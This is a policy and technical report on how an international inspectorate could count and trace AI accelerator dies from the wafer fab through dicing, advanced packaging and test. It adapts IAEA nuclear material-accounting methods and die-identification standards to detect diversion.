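# Tracing AI chips from the wafer fab through packaging and test

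## How a wafer becomes a finished AI chip

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the arithmetic used to train and run large AI models. If governments agreed to limit or track these processors, inspectors would need to know how many exist, and the chip factory, or fab, is the natural place to start counting. Few fabs can make the main processor of a leading accelerator. They ship wafers, which are silicon discs usually 300 mm across, and each wafer carries many copies of one circuit. Each copy is called a die, whether it is still on the wafer or has been cut from it.

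Before a wafer yields usable chips, firms have to test it, cut it into dies, join the working dies to memory in a package and test the result. These firms are often different from the one that made the wafer, and they may be in another country. The inspectors' count of wafers ends at the fab gate, the point where finished wafers leave the fab. If that count is exact, can inspectors then account for every die until it is a declared finished chip?

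### From the fab to the shipping tray

Take a logic die (the die that does the computing, as opposed to the memory) of about 800 square millimetres. That is roughly the size of the one in the H100, an accelerator that the American chip designer NVIDIA launched in 2022. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for 88 such dies if rectangles could tile a circle. They cannot, and engineers estimate the loss around the edge with a standard approximation:

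N ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of the die. The result is about 65 dies per wafer.

In the last step at the fab, electrical measurements are taken on small test structures in the gaps between the dies. These show whether the manufacturing process ran properly across the wafer, but not which of the 65 dies work. The dies themselves are tested at wafer probe, where a machine lowers a card of very fine contacts onto each die in turn, runs a test program and records the die's position and whether it passed in a wafer map. A die that fails is a reject. However, designers build spare blocks into large processors, so a die with a faulty block may still be sold as a working product with that block switched off. The number of "good" dies on a wafer therefore depends partly on what the designer is willing to accept at the time.

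Some finished wafers wait in storage before packaging. Onto Innovation, which supplies inspection equipment and software to chipmakers, describes one reason in *Intelligent Innovation Using Machine Learning* (2025). Software uses fab measurements to predict how a wafer's dies would perform in their final test after packaging. The fab tags wafers with poor predicted results "last to ship" and moves them to a wafer bank, while the rest go out for dicing and packaging. This is a vendor's account of its own product and doesn't indicate how common the practice is. Still, it shows that a stock of finished but unpackaged wafers, which the industry calls a die bank, can have an ordinary commercial explanation.

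The next step is bumping, in which a plant deposits tiny solder-tipped copper pillars on every die while the wafer is still whole. The pillars will later carry power and signals. Some plants bump the wafer first and then probe it through the bumps. After bumping, a grinder thins the wafer from the back, taking it from about three-quarters of a millimetre to the thickness the package requires. Apart from occasional breakage, bumping and grinding don't change the number of wafers.

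Dicing changes what an inspector has to count from boxes of wafers to individual dies. The plant mounts the wafer on adhesive film and cuts it with a saw or a laser. A pick-and-place machine then follows the wafer map, lifting the passing dies into trays or onto reels and leaving the rejects on the film. Before the cut, an inspector could count boxes of 25 wafers, each box holding about 1,600 die sites. Afterwards, the silicon is in loose pieces less than 3 cm on a side, split between passing dies and rejects that are supposedly scrap.

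An ordinary chip would now go into a simple package. An accelerator needs to exchange data with its memory much faster than an ordinary circuit board allows, so the logic die sits next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on an interposer, a thin base with very dense wiring. Methods of this sort go by the name of advanced packaging. The best known is CoWoS, from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also makes most of the world's advanced logic wafers. The letters stand for "chip on wafer on substrate", and they give the order of the work:

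1. Machines place the logic dies and the HBM stacks on a wafer of interposers, and the plant fills the gaps and moulds over the top.
2. The plant thins this wafer from behind and cuts it into modules.
3. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that fans the fine wiring out to contacts wide enough for a server board.

Packaging complicates an inspector's work because dies cut from one wafer are mounted on another, so a packaging line handles interposer wafers that never contained any processors. The number of dies per chip also varies by product. The H100 has one logic die per package, while NVIDIA's later Blackwell accelerators have two, so nobody can convert a count of dies into a count of chips without the recipe for each product.

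HBM arrives at this stage as a finished component. The memory maker has already thinned several memory dies, stacked them and tested the stack. Once the stacks and the logic die share an interposer, one bad joint can ruin all of them.

For final test, the plant puts each package in a socket, runs it hot and under load, and sorts those that pass by speed and number of working blocks. Packages that fail are scrapped, which wastes the money already spent on dicing, packaging and testing, as Onto Innovation's *Predictive testing* (2025) points out. The company estimated that packaging, assembly and test made up nearly 30% of the total cost of a phone processor worth about $45. Far more money is at stake in each accelerator package, so everyone on the line has a commercial reason to keep good records of failures. A laser then marks the package with a part number and a lot code, and the chip is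 shipped in a tray to the firms that build boards and servers.

### Who does the work and who owns the dies

Most companies that design AI chips own no fabs and may never handle the dies themselves. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as its sources of wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as its sources of memory. A foundry such as TSMC makes wafers to other firms' designs. Packaging firms, called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), cut, package and test dies that others have made. NVIDIA relies on outside suppliers for every phase of manufacturing, and it warns investors that this reduces its control over quantities, quality and manufacturing yields.

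Two commercial arrangements matter most for an inspectorate. In the first, usually called turnkey, the designer orders packaged chips from the foundry, which does the probing, bumping, dicing and packaging in its own plants or hires subcontractors for some of it. TSMC runs its own CoWoS lines and passes part of the later work, such as mounting modules on substrates, to packaging firms like ASE, also of Taiwan. The foundry would normally own the material until delivery, although contracts differ.

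In the second arrangement, which is customer-directed, the designer buys wafers and the foundry ships them to a packaging firm the designer chooses. The designer owns the wafers from then on and pays the packaging firm for its service. Because the packaging firm does not own the dies, they generally do not appear as inventory in its financial accounts, and an auditor who worked only from those accounts could overlook a warehouse full of them. The relevant figures are in the firm's production system, which records each lot as it moves from machine to machine.

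Real orders can mix the two. NVIDIA leaves most purchasing of raw materials to its suppliers but may buy memory and substrates directly, so a single package can contain a logic die owned by the foundry and memory owned by the designer. The table shows the usual pattern.

| Step | What the plant counts | Who usually does it | Who usually owns the material | Where it may be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer probe | Wafers, with a map of dies | Foundry, packaging firm or specialist test house | Foundry if turnkey, otherwise designer | Mainly Taiwan; also South Korea, the United States |
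| Bumping and thinning | Wafers | Foundry or packaging firm | As above | Mainly Taiwan; also South Korea |
| Dicing | Wafers in, dies and rejects out | Foundry's packaging plant or packaging firm | As above | Taiwan, South Korea, China, Southeast Asia |
| Joining logic dies and HBM | Dies and memory stacks in, modules out | TSMC for most CoWoS work; some packaging firms | Logic as above; the designer may own the HBM | Mainly Taiwan, with much of the HBM from South Korea |
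| Mounting on substrate | Modules in, packages out | Foundry or packaging firm | As above | Mainly Taiwan |
| Final test and marking | Packages and rejects | Packaging firm or test house | Designer, or foundry until delivery | Taiwan, South Korea, Southeast Asia |

With turnkey packaging, an inspectorate can easily compare how many wafers went in with how many packages came out, because one firm records both. But nobody outside that firm has a second set of figures to check them against. With customer-directed packaging, the foundry and the packaging firm keep independent records of the same shipment. But the foundry can't track its dies after they ship, so it has to rely on what the customer says happens to them. This weakness contributed to the case in which TSMC-made dies turned up in Huawei's AI processors.

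National borders complicate tracing. NVIDIA says its supply chain is concentrated mainly in Asia and is expanding in the United States and Latin America. Building new fabs in a country does not by itself bring packaging and test there. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* (2023) examined how far American advanced packaging depended on offshore resources, and argued that packaging needed investment initiatives like those already under way for wafer manufacturing. A wafer from a new American fab may well go overseas to be made into a chip, and would then pass from one national inspectorate to another halfway through production.

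The order of steps is also not fixed. *A Global View Versus a U.S. Focus on Outsourced Assembly and Test* (Arjunamahanthi, Kottur and colleagues, 2025) reports that the industry is moving away from making few products in high volume and towards a more collaborative model in which packaging firms take a leading role. The paper gives a central place to wafer-level packaging, in which a plant does much of the packaging before it cuts the wafer. An inspection plan that assumed every product followed the H100's route would soon be out of date.

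### Why the wafer count does not settle the chip count

The number of wafers leaving a fab does not determine how many working dies reach the packaging line. In an invented but plausible example, 1,000 wafers carry 65,000 H100-sized die sites. The packaging line receives 39,000 working dies if the yield is 60% and 52,000 if it is 80%. A plant that achieved 80% but reported 60% would have 13,000 working dies recorded as rejects, and the wafer count at the fab gate would not reveal the discrepancy.

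How much a missing wafer matters depends on the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would require any set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be kept in declared and monitored facilities. A single wafer holds about 65 H100-sized dies, so even if only a third of them worked, one missing wafer could supply a cluster above the limit. Anyone diverting the dies would face a serious obstacle, because the dies are useless without HBM and someone willing to package them. But with a threshold this low, inspectors could not dismiss the loss of a wafer or two as negligible.

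*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes looser checks, with random audits of suppliers from fabs to data centres. It argues that auditors need not check every chip, because a data centre able to train a frontier model needs a great many of them. That reasoning holds for large diversions but is much weaker for enforcing the 16-chip limit. An inspectorate would have to know which standard it was enforcing before deciding how closely to watch a dicing room.

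### What the proposals for AI agreements provide

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a directory of who owns every AI chip, built by tracking chips from the fab onward. Shavit thought the total number of advanced chips would be relatively easy to establish, since fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better in 2023. The plants that dice and package wafers are less concentrated, so Shavit asks for secure and verifiable transport of the wafers, and later of the dies, at each step. If any go missing, the most recent holder is responsible. The chain of custody ends when the chip's unique ID enters the directory under its final owner.

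*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adopts the same rule about the latest holder, which is sensible because it gives each firm a reason to count what it receives before signing for it. But the rule only works when somebody can show that a loss occurred. If a packaging firm writes off 200 working dies as rejects, its records will show no loss.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes further verification measures. Key production facilities would register with a central verifier, and firms would document the transfer and storage of components along the supply chain, which Scher and Thiergart call chain of custody. Inspectors would visit fabs, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories, all of which they consider feasible within a year. But the adversary they have in mind is a state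 prepared to spend billions of dollars on evasion, and against such an adversary the firms' own records are weak evidence unless independently confirmed. They place their inventory audits at the fabs and leave the details of production tracking to future work.

The draft treaty names the stages most fully. Its Article VI starts monitoring at fabrication and covers HBM, logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly, with the aim of keeping new chips monitored until they reach a declared facility. Where tracking is not feasible, production halts until the treaty's technical body accepts the arrangements. Another article treats broken and defective AI chips as functional until that body has coordinated certification of their destruction. If negotiators extended this to dies that fail wafer probe, it would prevent the false-reject trick described above, but it would also require guarding a good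 deal of real scrap. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist. The commentary on the draft cites the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving a former missile plant. It also acknowledges that chips are harder to monitor, because their appearance reveals little about what they can do.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) briefly endorse chain-of-custody requirements but refer readers elsewhere for the structure of the supply chain, because others have covered it heavily. Their warning about access is more useful here. Leading foundries and chip designers owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and Harack and colleagues expect intense resistance to any mutual verification of production that might expose those secrets. The paper focuses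 mainly on proving that a chip contains no hidden modifications, which is also the subject of *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026). Counting dies is a more modest request, but it still involves yield figures, which foundries guard closely.

Some schemes start tracking custody too late to cover packaging. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chain-of-custody rules for whoever holds high-performance chips after manufacture, and a separate registry that collects production volumes and sales records from chipmakers and fabs. If a die disappeared between the fab's report and the finished chip, these two sets of records would not reveal the loss unless someone compared them with the packaging plant's output.

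Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) give the most confident assessment in *How to Catch a GPU*. They consider it technically sufficient "as of today" to track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and installation, and to control transfers and fabs. Their reason is that production is concentrated. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier accelerators use, three firms make HBM, and in the worst case governments could stop production altogether. Shavit describes dispersed packaging plants, but the two accounts are compatible because many firms can dice and package an ordinary chip, while very few can do CoWoS-class work in volume.

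Concentration makes it easier to find the plants that need watching, and halting production would stop further losses, but neither would help an inspector verify that last month's rejects were really defective. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only technical feasibility, setting aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that would determine how much an inspector gets to see.

Six of the eight proposals in their survey include some form of production tracking, and three include inspections of fabs. The survey has no category for inspections of packaging plants. None of the works discussed here explains how an inspector would check the packaging step. Shavit comes closest, because he identifies the handoff and assigns responsibility for it.

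## Declaring the plants and drawing up the balance

Nuclear inspectors have long dealt with a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civil plants to weapons, and it relies heavily on bookkeeping. Each plant declares what it holds, reports what comes in and goes out, and periodically takes stock. Inspectors then compare the stocktake with the books. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) likens this to the accounts of a bank. Vaults and guards make theft harder, while the accounts, if nobody has tampered with them, reveal that money is missing regardless of who took it or how.

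An inspectorate for AI chips could borrow most of this system. Before reconciling anything, it would need declarations of the plants involved, the products covered, the starting stocks, the reporting periods and the unit of count at each step.

### What firms and governments must declare

The list of sites to declare would be longer than the handful of advanced packaging plants that Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind. It would include every site that probes, bumps, dices, packages or tests in-scope silicon, along with the warehouses where firms keep die banks and the recyclers that take their scrap. Recyclers would be included because they receive the dies that firms write off as scrap.

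Inspectors would need to know more than a plant's address. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a system of chip accounts in which governments report the locations, specifications and identifiers of AI chips and of the machines that make them. It also borrows the nuclear practice of design information verification, in which inspectors compare a plant's real layout with the declared one and look for hidden rooms. Both ideas apply to packaging. An inspector who knows how many dicing saws and bonding machines a plant has can judge whether it could handle more dies than it reports.

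The inspectorate would then divide each plant into balance areas. Under the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the operator must be able to determine how much material crosses an area's boundary in each transfer, and how much is inside whenever stock must be taken. A small packaging firm might be a single balance area, while a large one might have separate areas for dicing, assembly, final test and the reject store. Smaller areas make it easier to locate a loss, but they need more counts and reveal more about how the plant works.

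To protect commercial secrets, the IAEA lets a government ask for a special balance area around a sensitive process step, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying the step itself. A packaging firm could use the same arrangement to keep inspectors away from its bonding machines, but anyone with the counts of what enters and leaves could still work out the firm's yield.

The product declaration has to identify each die design in scope. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to verify that they do not exceed a maximum number of chips, or that they make only authorised designs. Both checks require an agreed list of designs. For each design, the foundry would declare the die size and the number of die sites per wafer, and the designer would declare which packages use the die and how many copies of it each package contains.

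Deciding what belongs on the product list is harder at this stage than for finished chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. A logic die has no HBM until packaging, so the list would have to rely on features of the die itself, such as its matrix circuits and the interface that will later connect it to HBM.

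The next step is to declare opening stocks. Under IAEA rules, a country submits an initial report listing everything it held, including stored waste, on the last day of the month in which its agreement takes effect. The report is due within 30 days of that date. The equivalent for chips would cover boxed wafers, die banks, part-finished packages, finished packages and rejects waiting for disposal. The draft treaty allows 120 days for a first register, but that register lists clusters of finished chips and has no entry for loose dies.

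An omission from the opening stock is more serious than a later mistake. Inspectors use the balance to detect dies that disappear between two counts. If a firm hides a die bank before the first count, those dies never enter the books, and every later balance will close without them. Inspectors could look for the hidden dies only by comparing the opening declaration with production and shipping records from before the agreement.

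### From wafers to dies to packages

Uranium can arrive at a fuel plant as a gas and leave as solid pellets sealed in metal tubes. The IAEA tracks it through these changes by accounting for the weight of the element, whatever its compound or container. Chip accounts can use the logic die as their common unit in the same way. A wafer is recorded as the number of die sites it carries, and a package as the number of logic dies inside it. The plant still counts wafers or packages on the shop floor, so it needs a conversion record wherever the unit changes.

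| Step | Unit going in | Unit coming out | Conversion record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer probe | Wafers | Wafers | Die sites per wafer; wafer map of passes and rejects |
| Dicing | Wafers | Passing dies in trays, rejects on film | Dies picked and dies left behind, for each wafer |
| Joining and mounting | Dies | Packages | Logic dies per package; dies broken or discarded on the way |
| Final test | Packages | Good packages and failed packages | Result for each package |

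Without these records, an inspector could watch 40 boxes of wafers enter a plant and several hundred trays of packages leave it, and still not be able to tell whether the quantities matched. HBM stacks would need a separate ledger.

Converting wafers to dies looks like simple geometry, but the usual formulas are not good enough for an inspector. For an 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, the approximation introduced earlier gives:

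N ≈ π × 300² / (4 × 800) − π × 300 / √(2 × 800) ≈ 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8

Only whole dies are usable, so the count is 64. *Advanced MOSFETs and Novel Devices*, a set of university exercises by Hansch and Biba, uses a different formula. It subtracts the width of one die from the radius of the wafer before dividing the areas, which gives 58 for the same die. Over 1,000 wafers, the choice of formula would change the calculated total by 6,000 dies.

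Engineers know that these formulas give planning estimates. In *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas* (2005), de Vries compared several of them with exact counts and supplied coefficients to make them accurate enough. A calculator from the analysis firm TechInsights also takes into account the width of the cutting lanes, the unusable margin at the wafer's edge and the area used for test sites, all of which affect the result. The industry site AnySilicon advises designers to get the final figure from the foundry. An inspectorate should also get the figure from the foundry and then check it. This is easy because every wafer of a given design normally has the same layout, so one inspector can count the sites on a single wafer.

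The conversion from dies to packages depends on the product's recipe, and it is difficult to track because plants constantly split and merge lots. Dies from one box of wafers may end up in several trays, and the two dies in a package may come from different boxes. The IAEA has a procedure for this called rebatching, in which the operator reports the decrease in one batch and the matching increase in another at the same time, so that the total does not change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the record of each inventory change to show the date and, where appropriate, the sending and receiving areas. A packaging plant's production system should already hold most of this information.

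Reclassified dies need similar care. A designer may reject dies in January, then decide in March to sell them with the faulty blocks switched off. If the plant overwrites the old wafer map, an inspector can't tell an honest change of mind from a cover-up. Under IAEA rules, a correction has to identify the entry it amends, and the agency keeps a record of all changes. For dies, this would mean keeping the January map and adding a dated entry that moves those dies from rejects to good stock.

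### The balance equation

With these declarations in place, the inspectorate can draw up a balance for any balance area over any period:

**opening stock + receipts − shipments − recorded losses − closing stock = unaccounted difference**

The equation comes from nuclear accounting, where the result is called "material unaccounted for" (MUF). The IAEA writes it as MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE, where PB is the physical stock at the beginning, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical stock at the end. The part in brackets is the book stock, the amount that should be there. MUF is positive when inspectors find less than the book stock and negative when they find more.

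A nuclear plant that handles powders, liquids or gases hardly ever gets a result of exactly zero, because its scales and chemical analyses have errors and some material sticks to pipes and filters. The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects from a well-run plant, as a share of the material handled. The figures, which date from the 1970s, are 0.3% for making uranium fuel, 1% for reprocessing plutonium, 4% for separate scrap stores and 25% for separate waste stores. An uncertainty of 1% on 64,000 dies would be 640 dies, enough for 320 two-die packages, and an inspector could not tell a theft of that size from ordinary measurement error.

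Dies are easier to balance than bulk nuclear material because they can be counted, with no need to estimate how much is stuck in pipes. Where a nuclear plant handles only separate, identifiable items, such as complete fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects a difference of zero and investigates any other result, although the cause may be only a bookkeeping mistake. A chip inspectorate could apply the same standard. Counting helps most with scrap, which is the hardest thing to measure in a nuclear plant but can be counted piece by piece in a packaging plant.

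The comparison with fuel assemblies makes dies seem slightly easier to account for than they are, though. The IAEA treats material as items only if each unit is individually identifiable. It classes fuel pellets as bulk material when nobody identifies them individually, even though they can be counted. Loose dies with no readable identity are like those pellets. A count would show that 100 dies are missing, but not that somebody has swapped 100 good dies for 100 dead ones.

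Still, a balance based on counts alone would be worth starting early. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an agreement in stages, with unique IDs and a chip registry in the first phase and a chain of custody in the second. Inspectors could start counting dies before the IDs were in place.

The term "recorded losses" needs a strict definition. The IAEA lets operators reclassify waste that they cannot currently recover as "retained waste", which stays on site and under safeguards but no longer counts in the balance area's inventory. Copying this rule for chips would be a mistake. It would be safer to extend the draft treaty's rule on broken chips to dies. Every rejected die would stay in the closing stock until inspectors had confirmed its destruction, and would then be recorded as a loss. The same would apply to the fragments of a wafer that breaks during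 thinning.

The equation covers activity within a balance area. For shipments between areas, inspectors need a second figure, the sender–receiver difference, which is the quantity the sending plant reports shipping minus the quantity the receiving plant reports receiving. In the IAEA's example, the sender declares a drum of uranium oxide as 100 kg and the receiver measures it as 95 kg, so the difference is 5 kg. Similarly, if a foundry ships 1,000 wafers and the packaging firm unpacks 999, the difference is one wafer, or 64 dies.

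Under the IAEA rules, the receiving plant first records the sender's figure. If its own measurement differs, it reports the difference as a separate adjustment, dated to the day it established the discrepancy. Without that rule, the foundry could record shipping 1,000 wafers and the packaging firm receiving 999, and both plants' balances would close. Nobody would notice the missing wafer unless they compared the two sets of books.

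### A thousand wafers

Suppose an empty packaging plant receives 1,000 wafers, each with 64 die sites of 800 mm². It probes and dices the wafers, packages the good dies in pairs, tests the packages and ships those that pass. For simplicity, assume nothing breaks. The yields here are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way for any others.

- The plant receives 1,000 × 64 = 64,000 dies.
- At a probe yield of 70%, 44,800 dies are good and 19,200 are rejects.
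- With two dies per package, the plant starts 22,400 packages.
- At final test 5% of them fail, which is 1,120 packages containing 2,240 dies.
- The plant ships the other 21,280 packages, which contain 42,560 dies.

The shipped dies, the dies in failed packages and the rejects add up to 42,560 + 2,240 + 19,200 = 64,000. In the balance equation, the failed packages and the rejects are closing stock, because they are still in the building:

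0 + 64,000 − 42,560 − 0 − 21,440 = 0

Suppose the plant's managers want to divert some chips. They record 2% of the good dies as rejects and take them out of the building. These 896 dies are enough for 448 packages. The official line now has 43,904 good dies and starts 21,952 packages. About 1,098 of these fail, and the plant ships 20,854. The table compares the case without diversion, the falsified records, and what inspectors would find if they counted everything themselves.

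| | Honest records | False records | Inspectors' own count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies received | 64,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Dies shipped in good packages | 42,560 | 41,708 | 41,708 |
| Dies in failed packages | 2,240 | 2,196 | 2,196 |
| Rejects | 19,200 | 20,096 | 19,200 |
| Unaccounted difference | 0 | 0 | 896 |

The false books balance, and the only trace of the diversion is a drop in probe yield from 70% to 68.6%. To catch this by estimating what the yield should have been, an inspector would need to be accurate to within 1.4 percentage points. That is unrealistic when the yield changes as the fab improves its process and the designer can change the definition of a good die.

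The quantity also matters. If the diverted packages failed at the same 5% rate, about 425 would work. If each of their dies counts as roughly one H100, those packages could supply more than 50 clusters at the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s.

Counting the rejects solves this problem because the total doesn't depend on the yield. Whether 70% or 50% of the dies are good, the shipped dies, the dies in failed packages and the rejects must add up to 64,000. In the example, the books list 20,096 rejects, but the store contains 19,200.

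The rejects would be fairly easy to count. After dicing, they are still on the adhesive film in their original positions. Each wafer has its own sheet of film, so a photograph of each of the 1,000 sheets would be enough. The plant would have to keep the film, which it now throws away, until the inspectors had finished with it, but the film doesn't take up much room.

A photograph can't show whether the dies on the film are defective or whether they came from that wafer, so inspectors would also need to retest a sample of the rejects. Failed packages need attention too, since each contains two dies that passed wafer probe and may still work. For chips awaiting destruction, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests either having inspectors present and keeping surveillance equipment running, or storing the chips until they are obsolete. Storage would suit rejects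 well, because inspectors could count them on periodic visits without living at the plant.

### How often to report, and what to do about unfinished work

A working plant is never empty, unlike the building at the start and end of the example. Getting from wafer probe to finished package can take months, including waiting time. If firms start 1,000 wafers a month and each takes three months to finish, about 3,000 wafers' worth of silicon, or 192,000 dies, is in progress at any moment. A 0.5% counting error would be 960 dies, more than the entire diversion in the example. The accuracy of a busy plant's balance therefore depends mainly on how well inspectors can count unfinished work.

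Nuclear plants have the same difficulty with material left in their equipment, and the IAEA wants operators to reduce it as far as possible before a stocktaking. Packaging firms would resist emptying their lines, because they would lose output that customers are waiting for. A more practical method is to freeze the records at an agreed moment. The production system lists every lot and its location, and inspectors immediately visit a random selection of lots and count them.

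An inspectorate could also close the balance for each lot of wafers, as well as for each month. Each of the 1,600 dies in a box of wafers must eventually be in a package, in the reject store or on a list of confirmed losses. This avoids the problem of unfinished work, but the result comes months late and depends on good records of which dies went into which package. An inspectorate would probably want both kinds of balance, because monthly balances would reveal large losses fairly soon and lot balances would settle the exact figures.

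Reporting deadlines vary widely. The IAEA allows 30 days from the end of the month to report that month's changes, so inspectors may not learn of a 1 January shipment until early March. US nuclear rules, as reproduced by the trade-regulation site CustomsMobile, give plants 10 days to report a receipt. The draft treaty calls for a new register every 90 days and 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips.

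None of these intervals fits packaging well. Updating a register every 90 days is too slow, because a diverter could turn a stolen wafer into working accelerators before the next update was due. The 14 days' notice would be awkward if the treaty's annexes treated dies as chips, because every box of wafers going from a foundry to a packaging firm would then need advance approval. Foundries could file the notice while the wafers were still in the fab, but they could no longer redirect a shipment at the last minute.

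Plants could report continuously instead of monthly. The IAEA uses a version of this, called near-real-time accountancy, mainly for plants that process large amounts of bulk material. The operator keeps detailed records of each item and makes them available to inspectors almost as soon as they change. Packaging plants already track their lots by computer, so the extra cost might be modest. A plant could falsify a live feed just as it could a monthly report, but it would have to commit to a figure before knowing which lots an inspector will ask to see.

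The objection to a continuous feed from a packaging plant is confidentiality, because it would reveal the plant's yields, its volumes and how much each customer was ordering. The inspectorate could limit what is disclosed by keeping the feed inside the plant, where inspectors would read it, and by telling other governments only the unaccounted difference. Firms might still prefer monthly summaries.

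The cost of compliance also matters. In 2002 the NRC amended its rules on nuclear balance reports, which plants then had to compile twice a year, to reduce the burden on licensees. A sensible compromise for chips would have firms report transfers within a few days, draw up a book balance every month, and do a full physical count perhaps twice a year, with unannounced counts of individual lots in between.

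### Which chips to leave out

Fabs that make AI processors also make far more chips for phones and laptops. Tracking every die would overwhelm the inspectorate with irrelevant data, so an agreement has to exclude most dies. Scher and Thiergart expect negotiators to designate certain chips as AI chips and leave out the rest, as American export controls do.

Drawing that line by a product's intended use would be risky. Scher and Thiergart point out that many chips sold for running AI models could probably be adapted for training them without much effort. The same die can also go into different products, as NVIDIA's AD102 did with a gaming card and a data-centre accelerator. Before packaging, no one can tell from such a die which product it will become. If the agreement covers any product that uses a design, it should cover every die of that design, at least until the die is in a finished package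 of an exempt type.

An exemption for small quantities of loose dies, like the draft treaty's 16-H100 limit for finished chips, would be similarly easy to abuse. If each of ten packaging plants could leave 50 dies a month off its books as engineering samples, the total would reach 6,000 a year.

The IAEA's procedure for exemptions is a useful model. A country first declares all its nuclear material, including material in non-nuclear uses, and only then asks for exemptions, which can later be reversed. Similarly, a fab would report the total number of wafers it shipped, divided into in-scope designs and everything else. It would not need to track exempt wafers, such as those for phone chips, after shipment, but inspectors could open a box of them and check that the dies matched the declared size and pattern. If the declaration left out exempt wafers, a fab could ship AI processors labeled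 as phone chips, and the packaging plant's balance would never include them.

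## Giving each die an identity that survives packaging

Counting alone cannot catch a plant that swaps good dies for dead ones. To detect a swap, an inspector must be able to tell from a die, or from the package around it, which wafer the die came from and where on that wafer it sat.

Chipmakers already do much of this so that, when a part fails in a car or a server, they can find out which machines processed it and which other parts might have the same fault. An inspectorate could use the same records, but it would have to scrutinize them more closely than a quality engineer does.

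### One die, five records

A hypothetical die sits in column 3, row 6 of wafer 8 in lot A731. It will end up in an accelerator with two logic dies.

The fab scribes an ID on each wafer with a laser, usually near the edge. At wafer probe, the tester reads this ID and attaches it to the wafer map. Secrest's *Die Traceability* describes a map as a database file with a header that gives the date, the machine and the layout, and a grid that records each result, such as a pass for the die at column 3, row 6. Nothing on the die itself has changed yet, and dicing will separate it from the scribed ID.

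The tester can also write an electronic chip ID (ECID) into the die, usually by blowing fuses, which are tiny links that a pulse of current permanently alters. The general format comes from a 2013 standard, IEEE 1149.1, and a basic ECID gives the die's position on the wafer, according to Electronic Products & Technology (2017). An inspector can later read the ECID without opening the package by connecting an inexpensive adapter to test pins on the circuit board.

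The plant makes the next record when a machine lifts the die off the film. UTAC, a packaging firm, engraves a code on each substrate, and as the machine attaches a die, the plant's system links the die's position on the wafer to its position on the substrate. An accelerator die goes through several such transfers before it reaches its substrate, and each one needs its own record. Semiconductor Engineering's *Extreme Ancestry* (2022) warns that every change of physical form can break the trace if the plant does not record the labels before and after it.

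Finally, a laser marks the package with a two-dimensional (2D) barcode, which the transfer records link to both logic dies. The packaging firm Amkor offers this kind of tracing to carmakers' suppliers. *Adding Value with Unit Level Traceability (ULT) in Automotive Packaging* (Sattu, 2020) explains that a customer can start from the barcode or from an electrical reading and find the wafer, the die's position, the substrate and the machines involved.

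| Record | Entry for this die | Where it is | Use after packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer ID | A731-08 | Scribed on the wafer | The mark is gone, but the number lives on in the other records |
| Wafer map | Column 3, row 6: pass | Database of whoever probed the wafer | Available while the firm keeps it |
| ECID | A731-08-03-06 | Inside the die | Readable if the die still responds |
| Transfer record | Tray 512, pocket 14; interposer wafer K20-05, column 2, row 4; substrate 88412 | Packaging firm's database | Available while the firm keeps it |
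| 2D code | P88412 | Surface of the package | Readable by camera, but easy to copy or remove |

The 2D code complements the ECID because a dead die may not respond to an electrical reading, whereas UTAC points out that the package code usually remains legible on a failed part. For an inspector, this matters most in the reject store, where many of the packages will be dead. The patent application *Die Identification by Optically Reading Selectively Blowable Fuse Elements* (Fucili, 2019) describes another option, fuses that a laboratory can see under a microscope after opening the package. Opening the package destroys it, so this method would suit spot checks.

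Databases also keep records for a limited time. Amkor keeps these records for at least 15 years for automotive customers but for only 5 years for commercial products. A data centre might still be running an accelerator after the packaging firm had deleted the chip's records, so an agreement on AI chips would need to set a longer retention period.

### Standards for maps, identities and shared ledgers

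The records are useful outside one factory only if other firms can read them. SEMI, the trade association for the chip manufacturing supply chain, publishes the main standards.

SEMI E142 provides a common way to map anything that holds devices in known positions, including wafers, substrates, reels and packages with several dies. PDF Solutions' *Powering Semiconductor Industry Solutions Via Blockchain* (2025) dates the standard to 2006, with a revision in 2021. The standard gives each device a "virtual" identifier based on its place in the map. A plant can attach test results, transfers and an ECID to that identifier, and can use it to follow a die that carries no mark. Huntley, in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain*, adds that a firm can link the parts list of what it ships to the items it received from its suppliers. An inspectorate would want this link because it connects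 the foundry's wafer map to the packaging firm's output.

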